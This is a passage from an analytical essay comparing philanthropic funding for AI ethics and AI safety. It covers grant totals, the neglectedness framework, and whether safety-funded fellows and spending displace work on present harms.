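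Other donors gave to the same groups. DAIR started with $3.7 million from five foundations, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). Universities received larger sums. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center jointly ran the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which received $26 million between 2017 and 2022 from donors that included the Knight Foundation and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. In May 2023 Knight announced $30 million for an institute on ethical technology at Georgetown University. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put all commitments to "ethical A.I." by that summer at hundreds of millions of dollars. The term covered work that ranged from mitigating harms to using AI against social problems, so only part of that money went to present harms.

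Ten philanthropies, including Ford, MacArthur, the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations, made the first big joint pledge on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the Bletchley summit. They said they were contributing more than $200 million to reduce AI's harms and promote its responsible use. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* gave no period for the money, and its examples were of work the members already supported. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that some members had begun making grants. Nobody outside the coalition can tell how much of the $200 million was new.

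In October 2025 a second coalition, Humanity AI, promised $500 million over five years. Six of its ten members had belonged to the 2023 group (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard), so the two promises should not be counted as $700 million of separate money. The MacArthur Foundation said members would make grants from their own budgets and from a pooled fund. Each member had to support at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

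The pooled fund made its first awards in May 2026. The total in the Ford Foundation's announcement, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, includes $10 million for an open call planned for that summer. The remaining $8 million consisted of ten grants of $500,000 each and $3 million for AI Civics, a public education programme that begins in libraries. Data & Society (2026), the research institute in charge of AI Civics, said it would receive $2 million. DAIR and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour, climate and government, each received one of the $500,000 grants. Most of Humanity AI's giving probably comes from its members' own budgets, but without a running total it is hard to check progress towards the $500 million.

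### Money for work on catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, dominated the safety side's funding from early on. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* reported in 2019 that Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million to work on risks from AI and was potentially the largest funder of efforts to oversee the technology. Half of that was a single grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown.

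Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the reasons for that grant. The funder thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. It wanted them to have better advice before AI became more powerful. One of its reservations was that CSET might bring about regulation too early. Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought its total support for the centre to about $102 million.

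CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, later became head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the US government, and Open Philanthropy gave money to RAND after he moved there. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records the first gift, $5.5 million in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October and three further gifts totalling $13.5 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists $2.5 million more in May 2025, bringing the total to $32 million, all of which Matheny could spend at his discretion.

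Funding then began to grow very fast. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a Coefficient Giving post from the second half of 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). The funder was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 and had committed $352 million in August alone. It separately committed $65 million to biosecurity in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by the time of the post. Coefficient Giving said it was moving quickly mainly because many experts now expected transformative AI sooner and because it wanted organisations to be ready for a wave of new donors.

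Individual grants grew as well. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, was expected to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, was expected to receive $68 million over three. The grant to Resolution exceeds what Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year and is 20 times the pooled fund's first round.

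Several other funders give to the same field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, gave roughly $30 million and planned to give $100 million. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025, a small part of its spending on AI. Smaller sources include Manifund, a platform for public grant applications that distributed about $6 million, and Lightcone Commons, a new fund with about $20 million to give in 2026.

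Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed at least $50 million in 2025 and may direct about $350 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is a guess based on doubling the first half's increase in the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million to $266 million.

Together, these sources suggest roughly $500 million to $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2026 estimate includes about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, though it is doubtful that the foundation belongs in this group.

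### The figures side by side

The table lists the main amounts by date. Adding up the columns could count some money twice, because Coefficient's totals may include some of the gifts to RAND.

| Date | Work on present harms | Work on catastrophic risk | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | $26m to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | | Received |
| January 2019 | | $55m over five years to CSET | Commitment |
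| 2019–2023 | $6.76m from Ford and MacArthur to three groups | | Commitments |
| 2021 | | $46.9m more to CSET | Commitments |
| April 2023 – May 2025 | | $32m to RAND | Gifts awarded |
| November 2023 | Over $200m from ten philanthropies, no period given | | Pledge, partly work already under way |
| 2024 | | $168m from Coefficient Giving | Commitments |
| December 2024 – September 2025 | | $11.1m from Longview's Frontier AI Fund | Paid |
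| 2025 | | $351m from Coefficient Giving | Commitments |
| October 2025 | $500m over five years from Humanity AI | | Pledge |
| May 2026 | $8m from Humanity AI's pooled fund | | Commitments |
| May 2026 | $10m for Humanity AI's open call | | Pledge |
| August 2026 | | $352m from Coefficient Giving | Commitments |
| All of 2026 | | Over $1bn from Coefficient Giving | Forecast of commitments |

Governments also funded research, and they did not consistently favour one side. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Amazon promised $20 million over three years from 2019 for research on fairness in AI. In May 2023 the foundation backed an institute for trustworthy AI in law and society, led by the University of Maryland, with another $20 million. The foundation's programme on safe learning systems, which covered topics such as unexpected failures and the inner workings of models,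 had $20 million for 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

The British government, by contrast, gave more to its frontier AI taskforce than to Responsible AI UK, a consortium led by the University of Southampton. The consortium received £31 million from the government's research funding body in June 2023, less than a third of what ministers had given the taskforce two months earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the taskforce was a government team, while the consortium mostly supports academics.

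The table leaves out company spending. A rough estimate based on staff numbers put 2023 spending on the safety teams of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller firm, Conjecture, at $32 million, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. Technology companies also employed people to work on bias, privacy and abuse, but no comparable estimate exists for them, so counting only the safety teams would skew the comparison.

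### Why the totals conflict

Figures for a funder's giving in a given year are likely to differ. For 2025, Coefficient Giving reports $351 million, while its public grants add up to about $400 million. The larger figure includes all public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, so it probably includes some grants that Coefficient does not class as AI safety. It also omits grants that Coefficient never published. The first error raises the total and the second lowers it, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

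Counts for 2024 differ from Coefficient's $168 million for a similar reason. The people who compile them review individual grants and look mainly for research on the dangers of advanced AI, while Coefficient's total also covers security and fieldbuilding. According to one such narrow count, Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety in 2022 and $46 million in 2023. If those figures are right, the largest funder on the safety side gave less in the year when critics complained most loudly about its influence. But a single year's drop means little, because a few large grants can greatly change an annual total.

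Award totals can also differ from a year's spending, because most databases assign an entire grant to the year it was awarded. The main safety funders awarded about $43 million in 2017, but the field spent an estimated $9 million that year. Most of the $43 million was a three-year, $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Likewise, even if Coefficient commits $1 billion in 2026, the field will not spend that much that year, because some of the grants cover several years. Epoch's $68 million, for example, will pay for about $23 million of work a year.

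Funders also give to each other. Open Philanthropy granted Longview almost $16 million in October 2024 and provided about 40% of the 2022 income of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individual researchers. A list that credits both the original donor and the intermediary counts the same dollars twice. The totals of $500 million to $550 million and $1.8 billion above probably include some double counting.

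Even a funder's own figures can differ. In its donor appeal *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview reported that it had directed over $50 million in 2025. A Longview employee later put the year's figure above $60 million. The lower figure may date from before the year ended. Both include funding for work on other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war.

### Grants that are hard to assign

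CSET is the most important borderline case because its grant was so large and so early. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under risks from advanced AI and justified it with concerns about accidents and arms races. But CSET covered emerging technology and national security in general. Its founding staff included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, and one of its stated goals was to assess technology in countries of interest to American policymakers. By 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. It also had money from the Hewlett Foundation, which had also helped fund the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative.

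CSET's $55 million grant covered 2019 to 2023, the same years as the $6.76 million that Ford and MacArthur awarded to three ethics groups, the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and DAIR. If only an eighth of CSET's work concerned catastrophic risk, that share of its grant would still slightly exceed the three groups' combined grants. The comparison with the wider field is less certain. Adding the $26 million for the MIT and Harvard initiative brings the present-harms total to about $33 million. At least 60% of CSET's work would have to concern catastrophic risk for its share of the grant to exceed that total, and other foundations' grants would raise the threshold.

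The gifts to RAND pose the same difficulty. The first paid for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, as Open Philanthropy noted at the time. Later gifts also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies, neither of which is mainly about AI catastrophe. A critic concerned with influence in Washington might reasonably count the training programme in full and leave out the rest.

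Humanity AI's total should also be discounted, because some of the money may not go to work on present harms. It can fund education and the arts, and protecting artists' ownership of their work addresses a present harm only on a broad definition. One of the first ten grants went to the Council on Foreign Relations for analysis of AI issues facing the United States and the world. But the examples for Humanity AI's "security" area, which sounds like the safety side's subject, are driverless cars and automated lending decisions.

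Some donors belong to both camps. Omidyar Network's version of the 2023 announcement, *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, quotes its senior vice president on steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms". The Packard Foundation joined both coalitions and contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million that leading AI companies set up with philanthropic partners. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects on biological threats and on AI agents that scheme against their users.

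The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, could soon outspend everyone else, and it fits neither side well. Its chair, Taylor (2026), wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That sum covers curing diseases, jobs and community programmes as well as AI resilience, the part nearest to the safety side. Zaremba said in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Most AI ethics critics would call the last of these a present harm.

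The OpenAI Foundation has also given $50 million to community groups and promised another $50 million for 2026. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million of the first $50 million went to 208 organisations as unrestricted grants. Because the recipients can spend this money as they like, it makes little sense to count it as funding for work on either present or catastrophic harms.

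### Was it ever "almost none"?

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Apart from that gift, the main funders close to effective altruism awarded about $1 million for AI safety in 2015 and less than $7 million in 2016. Their awards rose to $43 million in 2017, when they included a grant to OpenAI, and fell to $4 million in 2018.

The same funders awarded about $64 million in 2019, but the total falls below $10 million without the grant to CSET, which was then new. Someone who regards CSET as an ordinary national security think tank can therefore defend "almost none" for that year, although the funder itself classed the grant as work on AI risk. In 2020, when awards came to about $20 million, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risks from AI.

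After that, the claim becomes much harder to defend. Awards reached $91 million in 2021 and $119 million in 2022. The 2022 total includes about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Some of its grants may never have been paid. Neither total includes the cryptocurrency worth about $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. The institute could spread that gift over many years, and it also works on dangers besides AI. Still, this one gift to a safety-side organisation was larger than the sum Humanity AI's ten foundations promised four years later.

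By 2023, when critics pressed the charge hardest, the two sides may have had similar amounts of money. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million to AI safety that year. The ten philanthropies promised over $200 million for the public interest in AI but did not say over how many years. Spending it within two and a half years would match or exceed the safety funders' annual rate, while spending it over five would come to about half that rate. The safety funders' $80 million a year is small for a problem that might kill everyone, but it is still a substantial sum.

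A defender can object that "almost none" was always a comparison with the money going into building AI. Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, more than 100 times the grants those three funders made for safety. That comparison supports the argument that safety research lagged behind the technology, but it has little bearing on the displacement charge, which concerns the balance between two causes that both had far less money than the industry. Anamitra Deb of the Omidyar Network told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that all philanthropy was "just a drop in the bucket" compared with the technology companies.

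From 2024 onwards, the safety side had far more philanthropic funding. Coefficient's commitments for 2025 were three and a half times Humanity AI's yearly average, and its forecast for 2026 is more than ten times that average. With the other funders included, the ratio for 2026 approaches 18 to 1. Even if Coefficient's $1 billion were spread evenly over three years to allow for long grants, that one round of commitments would provide more than $330 million a year.

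These ratios overstate the gap somewhat, because Humanity AI is only part of present-harms philanthropy. Foundations outside the coalition give to civil rights and privacy groups, some of which work on AI. But the other large initiative in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) would not close the gap. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others promised $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, to build AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers. Very little of that money will go to people who investigate what AI gets wrong.

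## Does neglectedness answer the charge?

Funders on the safety side choose between problems with a standard method that favours those few other people are working on. The first money to reach a problem usually pays for the best opportunities, so a dollar tends to achieve more where little has been spent. This argument can justify where the next dollar goes without showing where money, people and time would have gone if nobody had worked on catastrophic risk, which is what the displacement charge is about.

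### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The method goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later became chief executive of Open Philanthropy. In 2014, when Open Philanthropy was still a GiveWell project, his *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* listed three criteria for a promising cause. Importance was how much good a policy change would do, tractability was the prospect of achieving it, and crowdedness was how much advocacy there already was for similar goals. He warned that he could judge all three only roughly and that they overlapped, since a newcomer has a better chance of changing a field that still has gaps.

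Open Philanthropy later stated the third quality in reverse and called it neglectedness. In *Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving says that, other things being equal, it prefers causes that receive less attention from others, especially other major philanthropists.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, worked with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to turn the list into a formula. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines each quality as a ratio:

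- Scale (importance) is the good done for each percentage point of the problem solved.
- Solvability (tractability) is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar, or one extra person, provides.

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages:

**(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar**

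The formula is true by definition, so it cannot settle an argument about AI by itself. It is useful because it splits a hard question into three parts that people can estimate separately. Neglectedness is the easiest of the three to measure because it depends only on how much money or labour a problem already receives. An extra $1 million increases funding for a $10 million field by 10% and for a $1 billion field by 0.1%.

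### A worked example

Whether the larger percentage increase does more good depends on how benefits grow with spending. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources does about the same amount of good. If *R* is the money a problem receives and *S* is its scale adjusted for tractability, the total benefit is *S* × log *R*. The value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve, *S/R*, which doubles if *S* doubles and halves if *R* doubles.

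Suppose work on catastrophic risk receives $1 billion a year and work on present harms receives $100 million. If the two problems had the same adjusted scale, the next dollar would do ten times as much good on present harms. It would do more good on catastrophic risk only if that problem's adjusted scale were more than ten times larger.

The two amounts are illustrative. They roughly match what the largest safety funder expected to commit in 2026 and what the main coalition of foundations concerned with AI and society had promised per year, but they leave out other donors, governments and companies. If regulators, civil rights groups and corporate fairness teams spend another $400 million on present harms, the threshold falls from ten to two. If the original amounts are reversed, catastrophic risk takes priority unless its adjusted scale is less than a tenth that of present harms.

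| Catastrophic risk, per year | Present harms, per year | The next dollar favours catastrophic risk if its adjusted scale is more than |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | 10 times that of present harms |
| $1 billion | $500 million | 2 times that of present harms |
| $100 million | $1 billion | one-tenth that of present harms |

Swapping the two budgets moves the threshold by a factor of 100. Someone who used the argument when catastrophic risk had less funding therefore has to make a much stronger claim about the scale of that risk to use the argument now.

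Tractability can change the threshold just as much. Suppose doubling the money for present harms would solve 10% of the problem, while doubling it for catastrophic risk would solve only 1%. With the budgets in the first row, catastrophic risk would need to be more than 100 times as large before any adjustment. Critics who think nobody knows how to prevent a loss of control over AI can argue from low tractability without denying that such a loss would be terrible. The formula also assumes that more money helps, but a grant that speeds up dangerous technology does harm even in a neglected field.

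A larger problem should not get all the money, either. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, Oehlsen (2024) explains how Open Philanthropy, where she was managing director, compared causes in health and economic development. It aimed to fund the best opportunities until an additional dollar would do equal good in every cause. If returns are logarithmic, that means dividing the money in proportion to each cause's adjusted scale. If catastrophic risk were three times as large as present harms, the best split of the $1.1 billion in the first row would be $825 million and $275 million, and present harms would be underfunded by $175 million. A ratio of ten would justify the existing split, and a higher one would mean present harms already had too much. So a donor can rank catastrophic risk far above present harms and still think present harms need more money.

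### What counts as neglected

The result depends on what is counted in *R*. Oehlsen counts money spent on the same problem through channels a philanthropist might also use, and generally leaves out private investment. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct work on a problem and allows for indirect work when it estimates solvability. Either method is reasonable if it is applied the same way to both problems. Counting civil rights agencies as work on present harms while leaving out AI companies' safety teams would make catastrophic risk look more neglected, and the opposite choice would make present harms look more neglected.

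Funding is only one measure of how crowded a field is. Karnofsky pointed out that a policy area may have plenty of academic research but very little think tank work. AI had a similar imbalance between money and official attention. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that AI ethics had unusual success in attracting policy attention for such a young field, and that government documents on AI strategy overwhelmingly included large sections on ethics. Catastrophic risk could therefore remain marginal in official documents even after it had acquired rich donors. That was a fair reason to fund policy advice on catastrophic risk, but it does not show that the field lacked money.

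How neglected a problem looks also depends on how broadly it is defined. "Global health" attracts billions of dollars, but particular treatments within it may attract almost none. The Substack essay *The single-factor trap in philanthropy* objects to judging neglect for whole causes when donors pay for specific interventions. Similarly, a coalition can promise hundreds of millions of dollars for AI and society while nobody pays to check the software that screens tenants, and laboratories can have ample money for alignment research while some unfashionable approach has two people working on it. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, so a motivated person could make either side look neglected by defining its problem narrowly enough.

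### Neglected for a good reason?

A problem may have few supporters because well-informed people have judged it unlikely or hopeless. If all donors knew the same facts and wanted the same things, they would shift their money until no cause offered a better return than another. A newcomer could then learn nothing about where to give from the remaining differences in funding. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when people have bad reasons for it.

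The safety side thinks it has identified such reasons. Future generations cannot vote, buy anything or donate, so governments and markets give their interests little weight. Oehlsen adds that donors may overlook a cause because it is new, complicated or risky. All of this plausibly applies to catastrophic AI risk before 2023, but much of it applies to present harms too. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* notes that neglected causes often involve people who lack resources and influence, and this is true of many people harmed by biased software. A shopper wrongly identified as a thief can vote, but she has very little say over how a pharmacy chain sets up its cameras.

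Low probability would be a better reason to neglect a risk. Richards and colleagues had relied on it when they compared catastrophic AI risk with asteroid strikes. Price and Connelly began a reply in 2023, and Price developed it more fully in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The title is his proposed slogan for their rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention.

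Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Thiokol's managers agreed to recommend a delay, then overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, where billions of lives could be at stake, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, at about one serious accident in ten million flights. He concludes that people who want to set the risk aside carry a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to examine it.

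The obvious objection is that anyone could then demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward that is almost certainly a lie. Price grants that the objection is reasonable and that any practical answer must rely on expert judgment. He thinks the objection has little force here because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

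Price is right that "it probably won't happen" is a bad reason to ignore a possible catastrophe. But a low bar for studying a risk doesn't determine how much to spend on it. The same principle could support two research centres or a billion dollars a year. The aviation standard is also hard to apply. It is a rate per flight, and there are about 100,000 flights a day, but nobody has said what one "flight" of advanced AI would be. Price acknowledges that there are major figures on both sides and that time and money are limited. He recommends that people work on short-term and long-term risks together, partly to avoid wasteful specialisation.

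In the worked example, probability is part of *S*. Suppose a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as the present harms in the comparison, and that money is equally good at reducing either by a given percentage. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, its expected scale is ten times that of present harms, which is the break-even point in the first row of the table. At 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 1,000, and the tenfold difference in funding hardly matters. At 1 in 10 million, the ratio is one-tenth, and present harms take priority by a wide margin. Most of the disagreement between the two sides is over numbers like these, and counting grants cannot resolve it.

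### When the next dollar does more than the last

The logarithmic curve is a sensible guess for someone who knows little about a problem, but it can be badly wrong. When covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so the formula implied that the first dollars would be extraordinarily valuable. But raising the total from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could have supplied a vaccine to billions of people.

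Donny Feng, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several causes of increasing returns. Some projects need a large investment before they produce anything. People get better at their work with practice, and some standards and technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. Benefits in such fields often follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Feng's example is solar power. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy, mostly solar, in the first half of 2025, but solar still produces only about 7% of the world's electricity. He argues that more spending would also make earlier spending more useful by supporting storage and new grid connections, a benefit that a donor who avoided every crowded field would miss.

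Much policy work on AI probably has a similar curve. A campaign for a law may fail if it raises only half the money it needs, and a laboratory that tests frontier models needs skilled staff and secure computers before it can run its first useful test. If policy work does follow this curve, the formula overstates what a small grant for catastrophic risk could have done in 2015 and may understate what one could do once the field had working institutions. Groups that work on present harms can make the same point. If a lawsuit over biased lending costs $5 million and a group can raise only $1 million, its low funding is a sign that small extra gifts will be wasted, but a $4 million grant might accomplish a great deal.

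80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns are more common within single organisations than across whole problems. Coefficient Giving reports that, in its experience, the first dollars into a truly neglected field can be especially effective. This testimony is useful, but Coefficient Giving is judging its own grants, and donors are more likely to remember early grants that succeeded than those that failed.

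If returns diminish, the case from neglect weakens as money arrives. By the rough estimates available, funding for catastrophic AI risk rose by a factor of at least 36, from at most $50 million spent in 2020 to about $1.8 billion committed in 2026. On a logarithmic curve, the next dollar is worth at most 1/36 as much as in 2020, unless the adjusted scale has grown. Safety funders can argue that it has, since much more capable AI arrived sooner than most people expected and there are now more useful projects to fund. They may be right, but they would then be defending the spending on the grounds of danger and opportunity rather than neglect.

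Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, says that over the past decade it has come to put significantly more weight on importance, and that it can find good grants in causes that aren't neglected. It also says that a cause may become crowded, and that it periodically reviews its funds for this reason. It therefore does not need catastrophic risk to be neglected to justify its spending.

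### Where the money would have gone

Even if every premise held, the safety side would have shown only that an extra dollar does more good when spent on catastrophic risk. A foundation that cancelled a $10 million grant to a civil rights group and gave the money to an alignment laboratory could justify the switch with the same formula. The framework exists to encourage such moves. Oehlsen writes that Open Philanthropy reallocates money when it believes another dollar would do more in one area than in another. Neglectedness can therefore be used to defend displacement, but not to show that none occurred.

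Such evidence has to show what the same donors would have funded if they had never heard of catastrophic AI risk. Even a small fraction matters because the two fields are so unequally funded. If 2% of the $1 billion in the worked example would otherwise have gone to present harms, the loss would be $20 million a year, a fifth of everything that field receives. If none of it would have, present harms have lost no money, despite the imbalance.

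The blogger Scott Alexander (2021), in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, argued that almost none of the money for long-term AI risk would otherwise go to present harms. He was answering readers who had defended an article by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which urged people to worry about AI's current effects and not about superintelligence. Alexander pointed out that the money came from sources such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Elon Musk, not from a general centre for AI that could be persuaded to spend it on algorithmic bias. He thought that if the fund stopped giving to AI, it would probably spend the money on preventing nuclear war, pandemics or other existential risks, and that Musk would find another project of his own.

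The recent history of nuclear security funding fits this account fairly well. The MacArthur Foundation, the field's largest philanthropic funder, withdrew at the start of the decade, and total annual giving fell from about $50 million to $30 million. The FTX Future Fund had planned to give about $10 million a year, but it collapsed. Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap, because it had raised its standards for new grants and decided to concentrate on AI and biosecurity. If AI safety took money from anyone, it more likely took it from people working to prevent nuclear war than from people studying face recognition. This evidence is only suggestive, because it shows what donors declined to fund while AI was an option, not what they would have funded without it.

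Open Philanthropy is harder to fit into Alexander's argument than the Long-Term Future Fund because it never limited itself to existential risk. It also gives to global health and farm animal welfare, and in 2014 it was exploring criminal justice reform in the United States, a subject fairly close to biased algorithms. Oehlsen gives a reason to doubt that AI ethics would have received much anyway. The standard Open Philanthropy published in 2021 for its health and development grants required them to do roughly as much good as adding a healthy year to someone's life for every $100 spent. Malaria prevention and lead removal in poor countries can meet that standard. An audit of American hiring software would struggle to, though Open Philanthropy did not rule out domestic policy and supported campaigns on American immigration and housing rules.

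Alexander allowed that causes do compete for money in one situation. He recalled an article arguing that funds for research into cures for disabling conditions should go instead to social support for disabled people. That made sense to him because some agency or charity has to divide a fixed disability budget. Some AI money is like this. A government with a fund for AI research, or a foundation with a programme on AI and society, can move money from fairness to catastrophic risk without changing its stated purpose. So could Packard and Omidyar, which have shown interest in both kinds of harm, and people who have recently made fortunes in AI and not yet settled on a cause. Alexander's argument is much weaker for governments than for donors who were committed to existential risk before they became interested in AI. For those donors, who supplied most of the safety side's early money, it is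 strong.

### Are posts as separate as money?

The charge about staff needs a different answer because a senator's office cannot grow the way philanthropy can. Horizon, which placed the fellows at the centre of the 2023 controversy, says it supplies expertise the government lacks. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had seen the problem while hiring for CSET, where many applicants knew the technology very well but had no policy experience. He said it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, after which fellows and potential hosts choose each other.

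Zwetsloot said that hosts and fellows decide what the fellows work on, and that Horizon turns down donors who want to use the programme to influence specific policies. One fellow helped run the government's free home covid test programme, and others have worked on subjects such as auditing AI tools for equity. Zwetsloot also said in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that the programme does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices.

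However, Politico found that, as of August 2022, Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship said it would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. The passage could describe an open competition, but people who already worried about catastrophe would have been more likely to feel invited.

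Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine both pointed out that other groups pay for technology fellows in Congress, naming TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that has sent fellows there since the 1970s. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who finds outside funding improper in itself, but it may backfire as an answer to the displacement charge. If TechCongress or the AAAS could have filled the same position, a Horizon fellow may have taken it from someone with different interests. The shortage of experts is the better defence, because an office with nobody who understands AI loses nothing by accepting a free expert.

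Horizon also appears to have funded its rivals. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile in a database of nonprofit finances, lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to the TechCongress Foundation and $150,000 to the AAAS. If the listing is accurate, Horizon helped increase the number of fellows it did not choose. A suspicious critic could equally say that its money reached further into Congress than its own fellowship did.

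The shortage was real and has lasted. In October 2026, Irwin reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign...* that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first such person. He said that every other office had someone who covered AI along with several other subjects. Zwetsloot had told Politico in 2023 that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary, but the Horizon Fellowship was still recruiting in the summer of 2026 for jobs starting in 2027.

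A shortage of experts makes it less likely that a fellow pushed another expert out, but it also gives each expert more influence. Grants from two foundations add up, because Coefficient's spending does not reduce Ford's, but advisers compete for a senator's limited time and for the few requests the senator can put into a bill. An aide who knows a lot about dangerous pathogens and little about credit scoring may shift an office's priorities without anyone intending it. This could happen even if the aide's job would otherwise have gone unfilled, because the senator might have spent the same hour with a civil rights group.

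Offices told Politico little about their fellows, and the evidence of the fellows' influence is mixed. Two fellows attended the Senate's closed forum on AI in September 2023, and Open Philanthropy's own description of the programme mentioned drafting legislation. But Senator Young's office said its fellow was a biosecurity specialist with little involvement in AI policy, and Senator Heinrich's said its fellow always worked under senior staff. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on the semiconductor and research law, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired that person full-time. Offices have an obvious interest in playing down an outsider's influence. The Commerce case also shows how a free, temporary fellow can end up in a permanent, salaried job that other people would have wanted.

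Researchers face a similar choice with their own careers. Feng notes that money can move between fields quickly, while skills take years to build and are hard to replace. Someone who understands both machine learning and legislation can hold only one full-time job. Safety fellowships add to the supply of public servants if they attract people who would otherwise have stayed at technology companies. But if they attract recruits who would have worked on discrimination or privacy, they draw workers away from present harms, even when donors don't move any money.

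A fair test would compare the bills, hearings and letters that offices produced before and after taking a Horizon fellow with those of similar offices that took a TechCongress or AAAS fellow, or none, over the same period. If the Horizon offices did more on catastrophic risk and no less on present harms, the defence would hold. If their work on discrimination or privacy fell while that of the other offices held steady, the fellows would have displaced it, even if every fellow filled a shortage.

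## Do warnings about catastrophe reduce public concern about present harms?

Public attention is the loss critics name most often and the easiest to study with experiments. The experiments so far give little sign that reading about extinction makes people worry less about bias, lost jobs or misinformation. They are a much poorer guide to how editors, officials and campaigners spend their time.

### Finite attention

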